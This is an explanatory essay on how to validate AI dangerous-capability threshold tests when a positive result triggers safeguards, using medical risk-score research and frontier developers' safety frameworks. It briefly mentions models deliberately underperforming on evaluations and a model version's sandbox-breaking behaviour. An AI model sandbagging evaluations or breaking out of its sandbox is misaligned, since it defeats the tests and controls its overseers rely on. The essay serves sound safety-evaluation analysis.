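# Validating dangerous-capability tests when a positive result triggers safeguards

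## Threshold tests and the safeguards they trigger

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for abilities that could help someone do large-scale harm. The usual concerns are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or act on their own. For each concern, the company sets in advance a level of ability it considers dangerous. A threshold test is the evaluation, or set of evaluations, the company uses to decide whether a model has reached that level. A positive result is a finding that the model has reached it, or that the company cannot rule this out.

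A positive result triggers safeguards. Common safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges), access for vetted customers only, delayed release, and tighter security around the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run it without restrictions). A company that acts on a false positive needlessly obstructs legitimate work in biology and computer security, while one that acts on a false negative releases a dangerous model without protection. The tests' accuracy therefore matters, but the safeguards make it hard to measure.

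### If-then commitments

Developers link test results to safeguards through conditional promises, which Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the end of 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

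The scheme suits protections that are expensive or take long to prepare. Karnofsky points out that if a cheap measure would remove the risk, a developer can take it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without an elaborate commitment. He also sets conditions for a good tripwire, his word for capability X. An important one for validation is that a model with the capability would, by default, pose a risk to society if its developer deployed it widely without the safeguards. The unprotected risk is the probability of harm in that situation. A positive result therefore concerns wide deployment without the safeguards, which the developer then tries to avoid.

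Other industries set limits on risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. AI developers could in principle do the same, for instance by limiting how much a release may raise the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon.

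Companies mostly set thresholds on capability rather than risk, because they can measure capability better. Estimating the risk from a new model would require figures for how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled they are and what else stands in their way, and Koessler and colleagues judge such estimates still highly unreliable. They also fear that a company bound by a risk limit would have an incentive to produce low estimates. As a compromise, they propose that the company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the pathways from the model to the harm to find the capability level at which the risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the working threshold. A capability threshold therefore still depends on a judgment about risk, because whoever sets it assumes that a model at that level would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards, and that assumption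 can be wrong even when the test measures the capability correctly.

### One model, from threat to safeguards

Claude Mythos 5.1, whose test results Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, illustrates the steps. Developers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how, which they usually draw up with experts in the field. In the most important case here, the attackers are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The capability threshold defines how much help would be too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets it at the ability to significantly help such people with a weapon that has serious potential for catastrophic damage, and calls models at this level CB-1. To reach a higher level, CB-2, which concerns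 novel weapons, a model would have to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Testing these abilities directly would mean making a weapon, so developers use proxy tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry body's member companies, sorts these tasks by how closely they resemble a real attack. The least demanding test compares the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, testing can stop there. Otherwise, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills without which an attack would fail. Laboratory technique is a likely bottleneck for novices, so testers check whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory protocol.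 The most demanding tests simulate a large part of the attack with harmless materials. Some participants have the model and others do not, and the difference in their success is the uplift, meaning the improvement the model provides over a person's other resources.

Most proxies are much easier than the act they stand for, so Karnofsky argues that a poor score is reassuring but a good score on an easy test proves little. He also wants developers to define a "limit eval", the hardest test they could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but no practical test could then show this, so he thinks the developer should act on the strong possibility that the capability is there.

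A low score also has to reflect a lack of ability. Models may refuse a dangerous question they could have answered, or deliberately underperform, so testers try to elicit their full capability through prompting, tools or further training. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in a review of its first year under the policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. It considered it unlikely that the evaluations had seriously underestimated capability.

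Then someone has to decide which score counts as a pass. Anthropic originally specified its evaluations in advance. It stopped in October 2024, saying that predefined tests may miss new risks or err on the cautious side, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The current policy doesn't specify in much detail which evaluations will settle the question. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it makes the test's accuracy harder to check later. Without a fixed cut-off, an outsider has to validate the judgement of a group that considered many results together, and a different group might have interpreted them differently.

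Developers also want a positive result before a model reaches the dangerous level. Models can improve between tests through further training or better tools, so the result may otherwise come too late. Developers therefore add a safety buffer by setting the score that counts as positive below the capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of training methods, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. Anthropic later dropped that figure. It conceded in the same review that it had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A buffer of any size makes a test's accuracy harder to judge, because some positive results will, by design, concern models that have not yet reached the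 dangerous level.

In the *System Card* (2026) released with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on CB-2, describes a mix of automated tests and tests run with people, which assessed whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decisions on its periodic risk assessments and the deployment plans that follow from them.

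Anthropic then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, while Mythos 5.1, with looser restrictions, went to vetted individuals and organisations. This arrangement makes the model less useful to the public. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), biology blocks fell by about 40 percent in the next version, released in November, but its classifiers still block most biology research tasks and pass the user to a different model.

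### What a positive result sets in motion

Anthropic's framework has loosened over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, a CB-1 finding still triggers classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and several security controls. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It also publishes a risk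 report every three to six months, with an estimate of the risk that remains after the safeguards. The framework still requires Anthropic to delay in particular competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical models also need safeguards during development, because they could do damage before they are deployed. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite these rules.

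Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines critical capability levels and builds in a safety buffer by setting the alert threshold of its early-warning evaluations below them. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. Before the external release of a model that has reached a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, a result that a binary label of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" would not capture well.

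### Positive results in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main findings by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI announced the Critical classification in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and the two High classifications in the relevant models' system cards. The November entry comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which quotes a filing that Anthropic made ahead of its stock-market listing.

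| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Wording | Safeguards that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cannot rule out | The ASL-3 package: classifiers and tighter security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High | Refusal training, monitoring of conversations, action against accounts |
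| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | Treated as High | Automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced uses |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as CB-1 | Classifiers on the public version, vetted access to the other |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Cannot rule out Critical | Pause of internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
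| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Reached Critical | Full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers only |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Reached CB-1 | Same biological safeguards as in June |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated AI research | Reached, on expectations | Implications still under evaluation |

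In five of these eight entries, the developer either could not rule out the capability or chose to act as if the model had it, without claiming that it did. The safeguards can be the same whether or not the developer makes that claim. Between June and September, Anthropic went from treating its model as CB-1 to judging that it was CB-1, and kept the same biological protections.

The November entry differs from the others because Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models. Its threshold for AI research is met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. One day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, but that readers have too little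 of the forecasting evidence to judge the determination. Its consequences are also unclear. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. Anthropic's chief executive called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. It is a matter of interpretation whether the delay belongs in the last column of the table, and anyone who wants to credit a test with the harm its safeguards prevented will have to settle such questions.

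### How to describe the accuracy of a test

Medicine's standard vocabulary for tests that sort cases into two groups applies fairly easily to AI models. Each model either is or is not dangerous without safeguards, and each test result is either positive or negative.

| | Dangerous without safeguards | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
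| Negative result | False negative (miss) | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. Specificity is the share of the other models that it clears. A developer can usually raise one by moving the passing score, but this lowers the other. A developer who adds a safety buffer accepts more false alarms to get fewer misses.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous. It depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on the test's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. It flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and, by mistake, 18 of the 180 others, so only half of the flagged models are dangerous. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 90 of them along with 10 harmless ones, and 90 percent of the flagged models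 would be dangerous. A run of false alarms may therefore occur because dangerous models are still rare, even if the test is sound.

The difficulty is finding out which column a model belongs in. Waiting to see whether harm occurs is not a reliable check, because a positive result triggers safeguards that may prevent the harm. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts this way because forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

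A threshold test affects the outcome it predicts, because a positive result triggers safeguards. Suppose a test correctly identifies a model that would help novices make a weapon. The developer turns on classifiers, which stop the people who try, and no attack takes place. Anyone who checks the test by counting attacks will wrongly record the result as a false alarm, because the count would be the same if the model were harmless.

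In the preparedness paradox, successful preparation removes the visible evidence that it was needed. The usual example is the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, after which little went wrong and many people concluded that the effort had been wasted. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its safeguards worked and it saw little harm. It might then raise the threshold or drop the test, and release its next dangerous model without the safeguards that had prevented the harm.

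## Why prevented harm looks like a false alarm

Simple algebra can show how much the preparedness paradox distorts the record of a threshold test. Suppose a developer applies safeguards only to the models its test flags, and the safeguards prevent the same share of the expected harm from each one. Call this share the safeguard effectiveness, e, which ranges from 0 for useless safeguards to 1 for perfect ones. Scoring the test by the harm that occurs, without accounting for the safeguards, measures only its apparent accuracy.

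### The size of the error

Let TP be the number of true positives, FP false positives, FN misses and TN true negatives, all judged by what would happen without safeguards. With the safeguards on, only (1 − e) × TP of the dangerous flagged models cause harm, so an observer calculates:

apparent predictive value = (1 − e) × TP / (TP + FP) = (1 − e) × true predictive value

The other e × TP dangerous models look like false alarms. The misses stay on the record in full, because the developer released those models without the safeguards. This gives:

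apparent sensitivity = (1 − e) × TP / ((1 − e) × TP + FN)

Measured specificity also falls, to TN / (TN + FP + e × TP), but usually by less. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared models that prove harmless, remains accurate because the safeguards never affected those models.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, the test flags 100 models and clears 900. Without safeguards, 60 of the flagged models and 9 of the cleared models would cause harm. The table shows what an observer would conclude about the test, depending on how effective the safeguards are.

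| Safeguard effectiveness (e) | Flagged models that cause harm | Apparent predictive value | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | 87% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.6 on average | 0.6% | 6% | 90% |

The test is equally good in every row. But when the safeguards' effectiveness is 0.9, 94 of the 100 models it flags appear to be false alarms, and it appears to miss most of the dangerous ones. If two developers used this test, it would appear less accurate for the one with better safeguards.

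When e is above about 0.983, flagged models cause harm less often than cleared ones, whose rate is 1 percent. A naive observer would then conclude that the test's labels are reversed. The crossover value of e is 1 minus the ratio of the harm rate among cleared models to the unprotected harm rate among flagged models. It is lower for a test that misses more dangerous models. With 27 misses among the 900 cleared models instead of 9, it would be 0.95.

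These formulas treat harm as something a model either causes or does not, but the number of incidents also matters. Suppose a dangerous model would cause ten small incidents on average, and safeguards stop 90 percent of them. One remains on average, and if incidents occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one is about 63 percent. When that happens, the positive test result still looks right. If the model would instead cause a single catastrophe, equally effective safeguards would prevent it nine times out of ten, and the positive result would look like a false alarm. This error is therefore worst for the rare and severe harms that threshold tests concern.

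There are only a handful of real cases. The main positive results that Anthropic and OpenAI announced between May 2025 and November 2026 concerned six named models. If each had a 6 percent chance of causing harm despite its safeguards, as in the third row of the table, there would be about a 69 percent chance that none of them caused harm. If the test were worthless and the flagged models were as safe as the cleared ones, with a 1 percent chance of harm each, that figure would be about 94 percent. A clean record with six models is therefore likely in both cases, and is only weak evidence against the test.

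More cases would not solve the problem, because the observed rate of harm gives only the product of the true predictive value and 1 − e, where e is the safeguards' effectiveness. Working out either one requires independent evidence about the other. If six of 100 flagged models cause harm, the predictive value could be 60 percent with an effectiveness of 0.9, 12 percent with an effectiveness of 0.5, or 6 percent with safeguards that do nothing. When safeguards are strong, a small error in estimating e greatly changes the calculated predictive value. If e is actually 0.9, a developer that believes it is 0.8 will calculate a predictive value of 30 percent instead of 60. A developer that believes it is 0.95 will get an impossible 120 percent.

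### Risk scores that seem to decay

Hospitals have a similar problem, because doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. A risk score, which medical researchers call a prediction or prognostic model, estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack, from a patient's characteristics. The score corresponds to the threshold test, the patient to the AI model and the treatment to the safeguards. The medical studies are not about threshold tests, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

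Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, described how a useful risk score can seem to get worse. Doctors respond to its warnings, fewer patients suffer the outcome, and the link between the patients' characteristics and the outcome weakens. Lenert and colleagues argue that the more effective the score and the treatments are, the faster the score will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the score to the new data may not be the best response, and recommend including the treatments in the model.

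Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly, and it is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who suffered the outcome had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means it is no better than chance, and anything lower means the score tends to rank patients in the wrong order. For a test with a single cut-off, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 1,000 releases, the AUC falls from 0.91 without safeguards to 0.65 when safeguard effectiveness is 0.9, and reaches 0.5 at the crossover.

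A risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 percent of patients assigned a 20 percent risk suffer it. A score can rank patients perfectly and still predict twice the true risk for each of them. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poor calibration can mislead doctors and harm patients, and that researchers give it too little attention.

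In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how far the AUC can fall when nothing is wrong with the score. Using a published hospital risk score and real patient records, they simulated doctors acting on the score's warnings. When the score flagged a patient who had received no intervention, the simulation added one with a certain probability. If that patient had suffered the bad outcome, the simulation then erased it with a second probability, representing the intervention's effectiveness. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The score's real performance had not changed, but by the end it seemed to rank patients backwards, as the threshold test does beyond the crossover.

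Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction to recover the true predictive value. They divide the share of all patients whom the warnings saved from harm by the share who triggered a warning, then add the result to the observed predictive value. In the example of 1,000 releases, safeguards with an effectiveness of 0.9 prevent 54 harms, or 5.4 percent of all releases, and the test flags 10 percent. Dividing 5.4 by 10 gives 54 percent, and adding the observed 6 percent gives the true 60 percent. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the intervention's effectiveness and assumes that the score affects patients only through its warnings.

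### Why the usual repairs fail

A researcher might try to avoid the problem by looking only at untreated cases. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, tested this in a simulation, where they knew what would have happened to every patient without treatment. They generated 1,000 untreated patients, of whom about 20 percent had the outcome, and fitted a risk score with two predictors. They then generated 1,000 new patients to check the score, and gave about half of them a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. They ran 15 such scenarios 10,000 times each, varying who received treatment, how many did and how well it worked.

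When the researchers ignored treatment, the score overestimated risk in every scenario. In the default scenario, patients at higher risk were more likely to receive treatment, and only 76 outcomes occurred for every 100 the score predicted. When 75 percent of patients received a treatment that cut the odds by 70 percent, only 49 occurred for every 100 predicted. The AUC depended more on who received the treatment. It fell only from 0.67 to 0.66 when the researchers assigned treatment at random, but it fell to 0.59 when almost all high-risk patients received treatment, because the treatment brought their risk closer to everyone else's and made the two groups harder to tell apart.

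Leaving out the treated patients gave correct results when treatment was random. When treatment depended on risk, the remaining patients were at unusually low risk, which made it hard to judge how well the score performed for high-risk patients. Pajouheshnia and colleagues therefore tried inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to an untreated patient if similar patients usually received treatment. The few untreated high-risk patients can then stand in for the many who were left out. This gave nearly correct results in the default scenario, but it works only if every type of patient has some chance of going untreated.

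That condition failed in the scenario closest to a threshold test, where about 95 percent of patients with a risk above 18 percent received treatment. After weighting and exclusion, the estimated AUC averaged 0.57 and varied widely between repetitions. Ignoring treatment gave 0.59, which was closer to the true value of 0.67. AI developers aim to apply safeguards to every flagged model. If they do, there are no unprotected flagged models to give extra weight to, and no statistical method can use the release records alone to estimate how often flagged models would cause harm without safeguards.

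Corrections can also fail when treatment depends on something the researcher has not recorded. In one scenario, a hidden factor strongly affected both the patient's risk and the chance of treatment. The score was well calibrated, with 100 outcomes for every 100 predicted. Ignoring treatment gave an estimate of 76, while weighting and exclusion gave 38 because they removed the patients with high values of the hidden factor. This is a concern for anyone validating decisions like Anthropic's, which rest on a group's overall judgement of many results. If the group responds to signs of danger that it does not write down, an outsider who corrects for the recorded scores could get a less accurate result than one who makes no correction.

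The error can also spread into the next version of a test. HealthDay describes a simulation in which an intensive-care score for predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after researchers retrained it once, with sensitivity held at 90 percent. The hospital's records now included very sick patients who had survived because of the first version's warnings, so severe illness looked less dangerous than it is without a response. Another score for predicting death lost 8 to 15 percent because the researchers built it after the hospital had started using a score for kidney injury. Vaid, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that the findings apply equally outside health care.

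If he is right, an AI developer that adjusts its passing scores to fit past harm will be relying on a record that its own safeguards have altered. The kidney example suggests a second problem, since safeguards often cover more than the danger that triggered them. If a biology result leads a developer to vet its customers, the vetting may also keep out some computer criminals. The developer's cyber test will then appear to raise false alarms, even if that test has never triggered any safeguards.

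### When good accuracy accompanies harm

Safeguards can also make a bad test look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a medical centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the patients it would have helped most die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the score's AUC rises.

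Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is possible in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, which the old policy ignored by treating either everyone or no one. The new policy uses the score to treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. If the researchers know the old policy, the direction of the change in AUC, and whether the new policy treats high-risk or low-risk patients, they can infer whether the new policy helped or harmed the group whose treatment changed.

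| Whom the new policy treats | Whom the old policy treated | If the AUC rises, the new policy is | If the AUC falls, the new policy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row describes a developer that adds safeguards only after a positive result. If the safeguards work, flagged models cause less harm and become more like cleared ones, so the AUC falls because the policy is working. The developer in the second row protects every model by default and uses the test to decide which models can do without safeguards. If the safeguards it removes were preventing harm, cleared models start to cause more harm and become more like flagged ones, so the AUC falls because the policy is harmful.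 To interpret a drop in a test's AUC, an outsider therefore has to find out what the developer did before it had the test.

A rising AUC in the first row would mean that the safeguards had made flagged models more dangerous. This could happen in computer security. Suppose a developer flags a model that is good at finding software flaws and restricts access to it. Defenders lose a tool for repairing their systems, while attackers steal the weights or get around the restrictions. More attacks then succeed than would have with an open release. Each one seems to confirm that the developer was right to flag the model, so anyone who judged the policy by the test's accuracy would keep it.

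In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful policy could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They advise against planning to use the table to evaluate new scores, and offer it instead as a way to find out afterwards whether a score did harm when a hospital has used it without a proper evaluation. The assumption that the mix of cases stays the same is especially doubtful for AI, because each generation of models is more capable than the last. This can move the AUC in either direction regardless of the safeguards.

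### Forecasts that come true

Calibration is no more reliable as a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same simple setting, that a score that was well calibrated before it was used to make decisions will stay well calibrated afterwards only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or it had no effect on the outcome. For example, if the score predicted a 60 percent risk without treatment and 60 percent of the treated patients still suffer the outcome, the treatment had no effect. They conclude that a score that is well calibrated both before and after it is put to use is useless for treatment decisions.

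The same reasoning applies to a developer that forecasts risk without safeguards. If its forecasts were right before it had safeguards and still match the harm it observes with them, the safeguards are not working. A developer whose safeguards work should expect its forecasts to be higher than the harm it observes.

The developer could instead forecast the risk that remains after everyone has reacted to the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that such forecasts can be correct. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose a model's unprotected risk is 60 percent, and the developer strengthens its safeguards in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of p prevents a share p of the harm. The resulting risk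 is 0.6 × (1 − p). A forecast of 60 percent, which is correct for the unprotected risk, leads to an observed risk of 24 percent and looks like a large error. A forecast of 37.5 percent leads to an observed risk of 37.5 percent. Rewarding forecasters for matching what happens would therefore encourage them to understate the unprotected risk, which would weaken the developer's safeguards.

Such forecasts may also be uninformative. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts influence events. He also proves that these forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. This could happen if an AI developer adjusted its safeguards until every release carried the same remaining risk of 1 percent. A forecast of 1 percent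 for each model would then be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish the models that needed strong safeguards from those that needed none. The estimates in Anthropic's risk reports take safeguards into account, so even a long run of accurate estimates would not validate the test that triggers the safeguards.

### Warnings that leave the hazard in place

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves, because people act on them and change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that he contrasted economic forecasts with forecasts of natural events. Traffic forecasts have the same problem. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

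A storm warning, like a traffic forecast, changes people's behaviour. It may save hundreds of lives by prompting a coastal town to evacuate, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of its accuracy. Meteorologists forecast the storm as well as the damage, and evacuation does not change the storm. They can judge the forecast better by checking the storm's wind speed and where it came ashore. Famine projections are harder to check because food aid can prevent the famine itself.

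The safeguards that a threshold test triggers can prevent the harm it warns of, but they don't remove the capability it measures. When a developer puts a classifier in front of a model or restricts access to it, the model's weights stay the same. If the model could guide a novice through a dangerous protocol before the safeguards were added, it could still do so without them.

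## Deciding what a positive result claims

We must decide what a positive result is taken to mean before we can say how accurate a test is, because the test can be right about a model's capability and wrong about the harm the model would do. A positive result could support any of three claims. The capability claim is that the model has the ability the threshold describes. The harm claim is that the model would cause harm if the developer released it without the triggered safeguards. The decision claim is that acting on the result does more good than not acting.

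Suppose a test flags ten models. Eight have the dangerous capability, but only two would cause harm, because nobody able to misuse the other six would try. The safeguards are a small enough burden that, given what the developer knew, adding them was the right choice for all ten. The test's positive predictive value is 80 percent if a positive result means that the model has the capability, 20 percent if it means that the model would cause harm, and 100 percent if it means that adding safeguards is the right choice given what the developer knows.

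### Harm with and without the safeguards

Statisticians describe what would happen under different choices with potential outcomes. For a flagged model, let Y(0) be 1 if it would cause harm within two years of a release without the triggered safeguards, and 0 if it would not. Y(1) is the same for a release with them. The harm claim is that Y(0) = 1 or, since nobody can be certain, that the unprotected risk P(Y(0) = 1) is high. If A is 1 when the developer adds the safeguards and 0 when it does not, the outcome that actually occurs is:

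Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0)

For each release, one of the two terms is zero, so an observer sees only one potential outcome. With the safeguards on, that outcome is Y(1).

| Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect of the safeguards | What an observer sees with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None, as the model is harmless either way | No harm |
| 1 | 0 | They avert the harm | No harm |
| 1 | 1 | None, as they fail | Harm |
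| 0 | 1 | They cause the harm | Harm |

A false alarm and an averted harm therefore look the same. Removing the safeguards later would not show exactly what would have happened without them, because rival models and society's defences would have changed by then. Researchers usually estimate averages over many cases instead. If safeguards never cause harm, their effectiveness among flagged models is e = 1 − P(Y(1) = 1) / P(Y(0) = 1), so a risk of 60 percent without safeguards and 6 percent with them gives e = 0.9.

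*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls a patient's risks with and without a medical treatment "potential risks", and calls forecasting them "prediction under interventions". It recommends this kind of prediction for any risk score that guides treatment. Ideally doctor and patient would know both risks, but sometimes one is enough. If the risk without treatment is low, the patient may not need it, however well it works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, doctor and patient may decide against it. Extending this reasoning to AI is an inference, but it suggests that safeguards would be unnecessary if the risk without them is low, and that a high risk despite them would be a reason not to release the model at all.

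Pajouheshnia and colleagues showed in simulations that untreated cases are a poor guide to the risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues give a real example, PREDICT, a score based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it estimates a 15 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If her doctor changes the entry to "no medication", the estimate falls to 11 percent. The difference is no reason to stop the drug, because people who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the score leaves out. A record of unprotected AI releases could mislead in the same way, because most would involve weaker models that do little harm.

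A harm claim also has to specify the harm, the period it covers, and what protections the model would have without the safeguards. A model might cause no harm within two years but a great deal within ten. "Without safeguards" could mean no protections, or only those the developer gives every model.

### From capability to harm

Classifiers and access controls leave a model's capabilities in place, so a year without an attack cannot refute the claim that the model has a dangerous capability. Even if the model had been released without safeguards, a year without an attack would be weak evidence, because perhaps nobody tried. Refusal training, however, changes the model's weights, so a developer should say whether its claim is about the model before or after that training.

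Harm also requires someone willing and able to misuse the model. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that its model has the capability, and thinks that releasing a model with the capability unprotected has between a 0.1 and 10 percent chance of causing harm. If a model without the capability would do no harm, the risk of an unprotected release is between 0.09 and 9 percent. A positive result from a perfect capability test would raise that range only to between 0.1 and 10 percent. The developer would learn more by studying how likely the capability is to lead to harm.

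Anthropic acknowledged this gap when it released Claude Opus 4. It was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Most of the experts it surveyed thought that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, was important in the laboratory, but some thought others overstated it as a barrier. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that found no uplift, but the pilot had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so its result is weak evidence.

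Whether a positive result implies added harm also depends on the comparison used. Anthropic compared Opus 4's help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023. By that measure, a model could count as dangerous even if releasing it might add little harm because several rival models already offered the same help.

### Four meanings of risk

"This patient's risk" is ambiguous if the patient may start treatment after the forecast. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish four ways of handling such treatment and apply them to 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. They predict death within ten years, and the treatment is a kidney transplant. In the table, T is the time until death, V is the time until a transplant, and t is the ten-year limit. The percentages are for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis. The paper does not discuss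 AI, so the last column is an inference.

| Strategy | Risk | Patient aged 50 | Statement about a flagged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ t): death, with or without a transplant | 43% | It will cause harm, given the safeguards the developer normally adds |
| Composite | P(min(T, V) ≤ t): death or a transplant | 95% | It will cause harm or receive safeguards |
| While untreated | P(T ≤ t, T < V): death before any transplant | 34% | It will cause harm before the safeguards are in place |
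| Hypothetical | P(T ≤ t) with V set to infinity: death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% | It would cause harm if the developer never added the safeguards |

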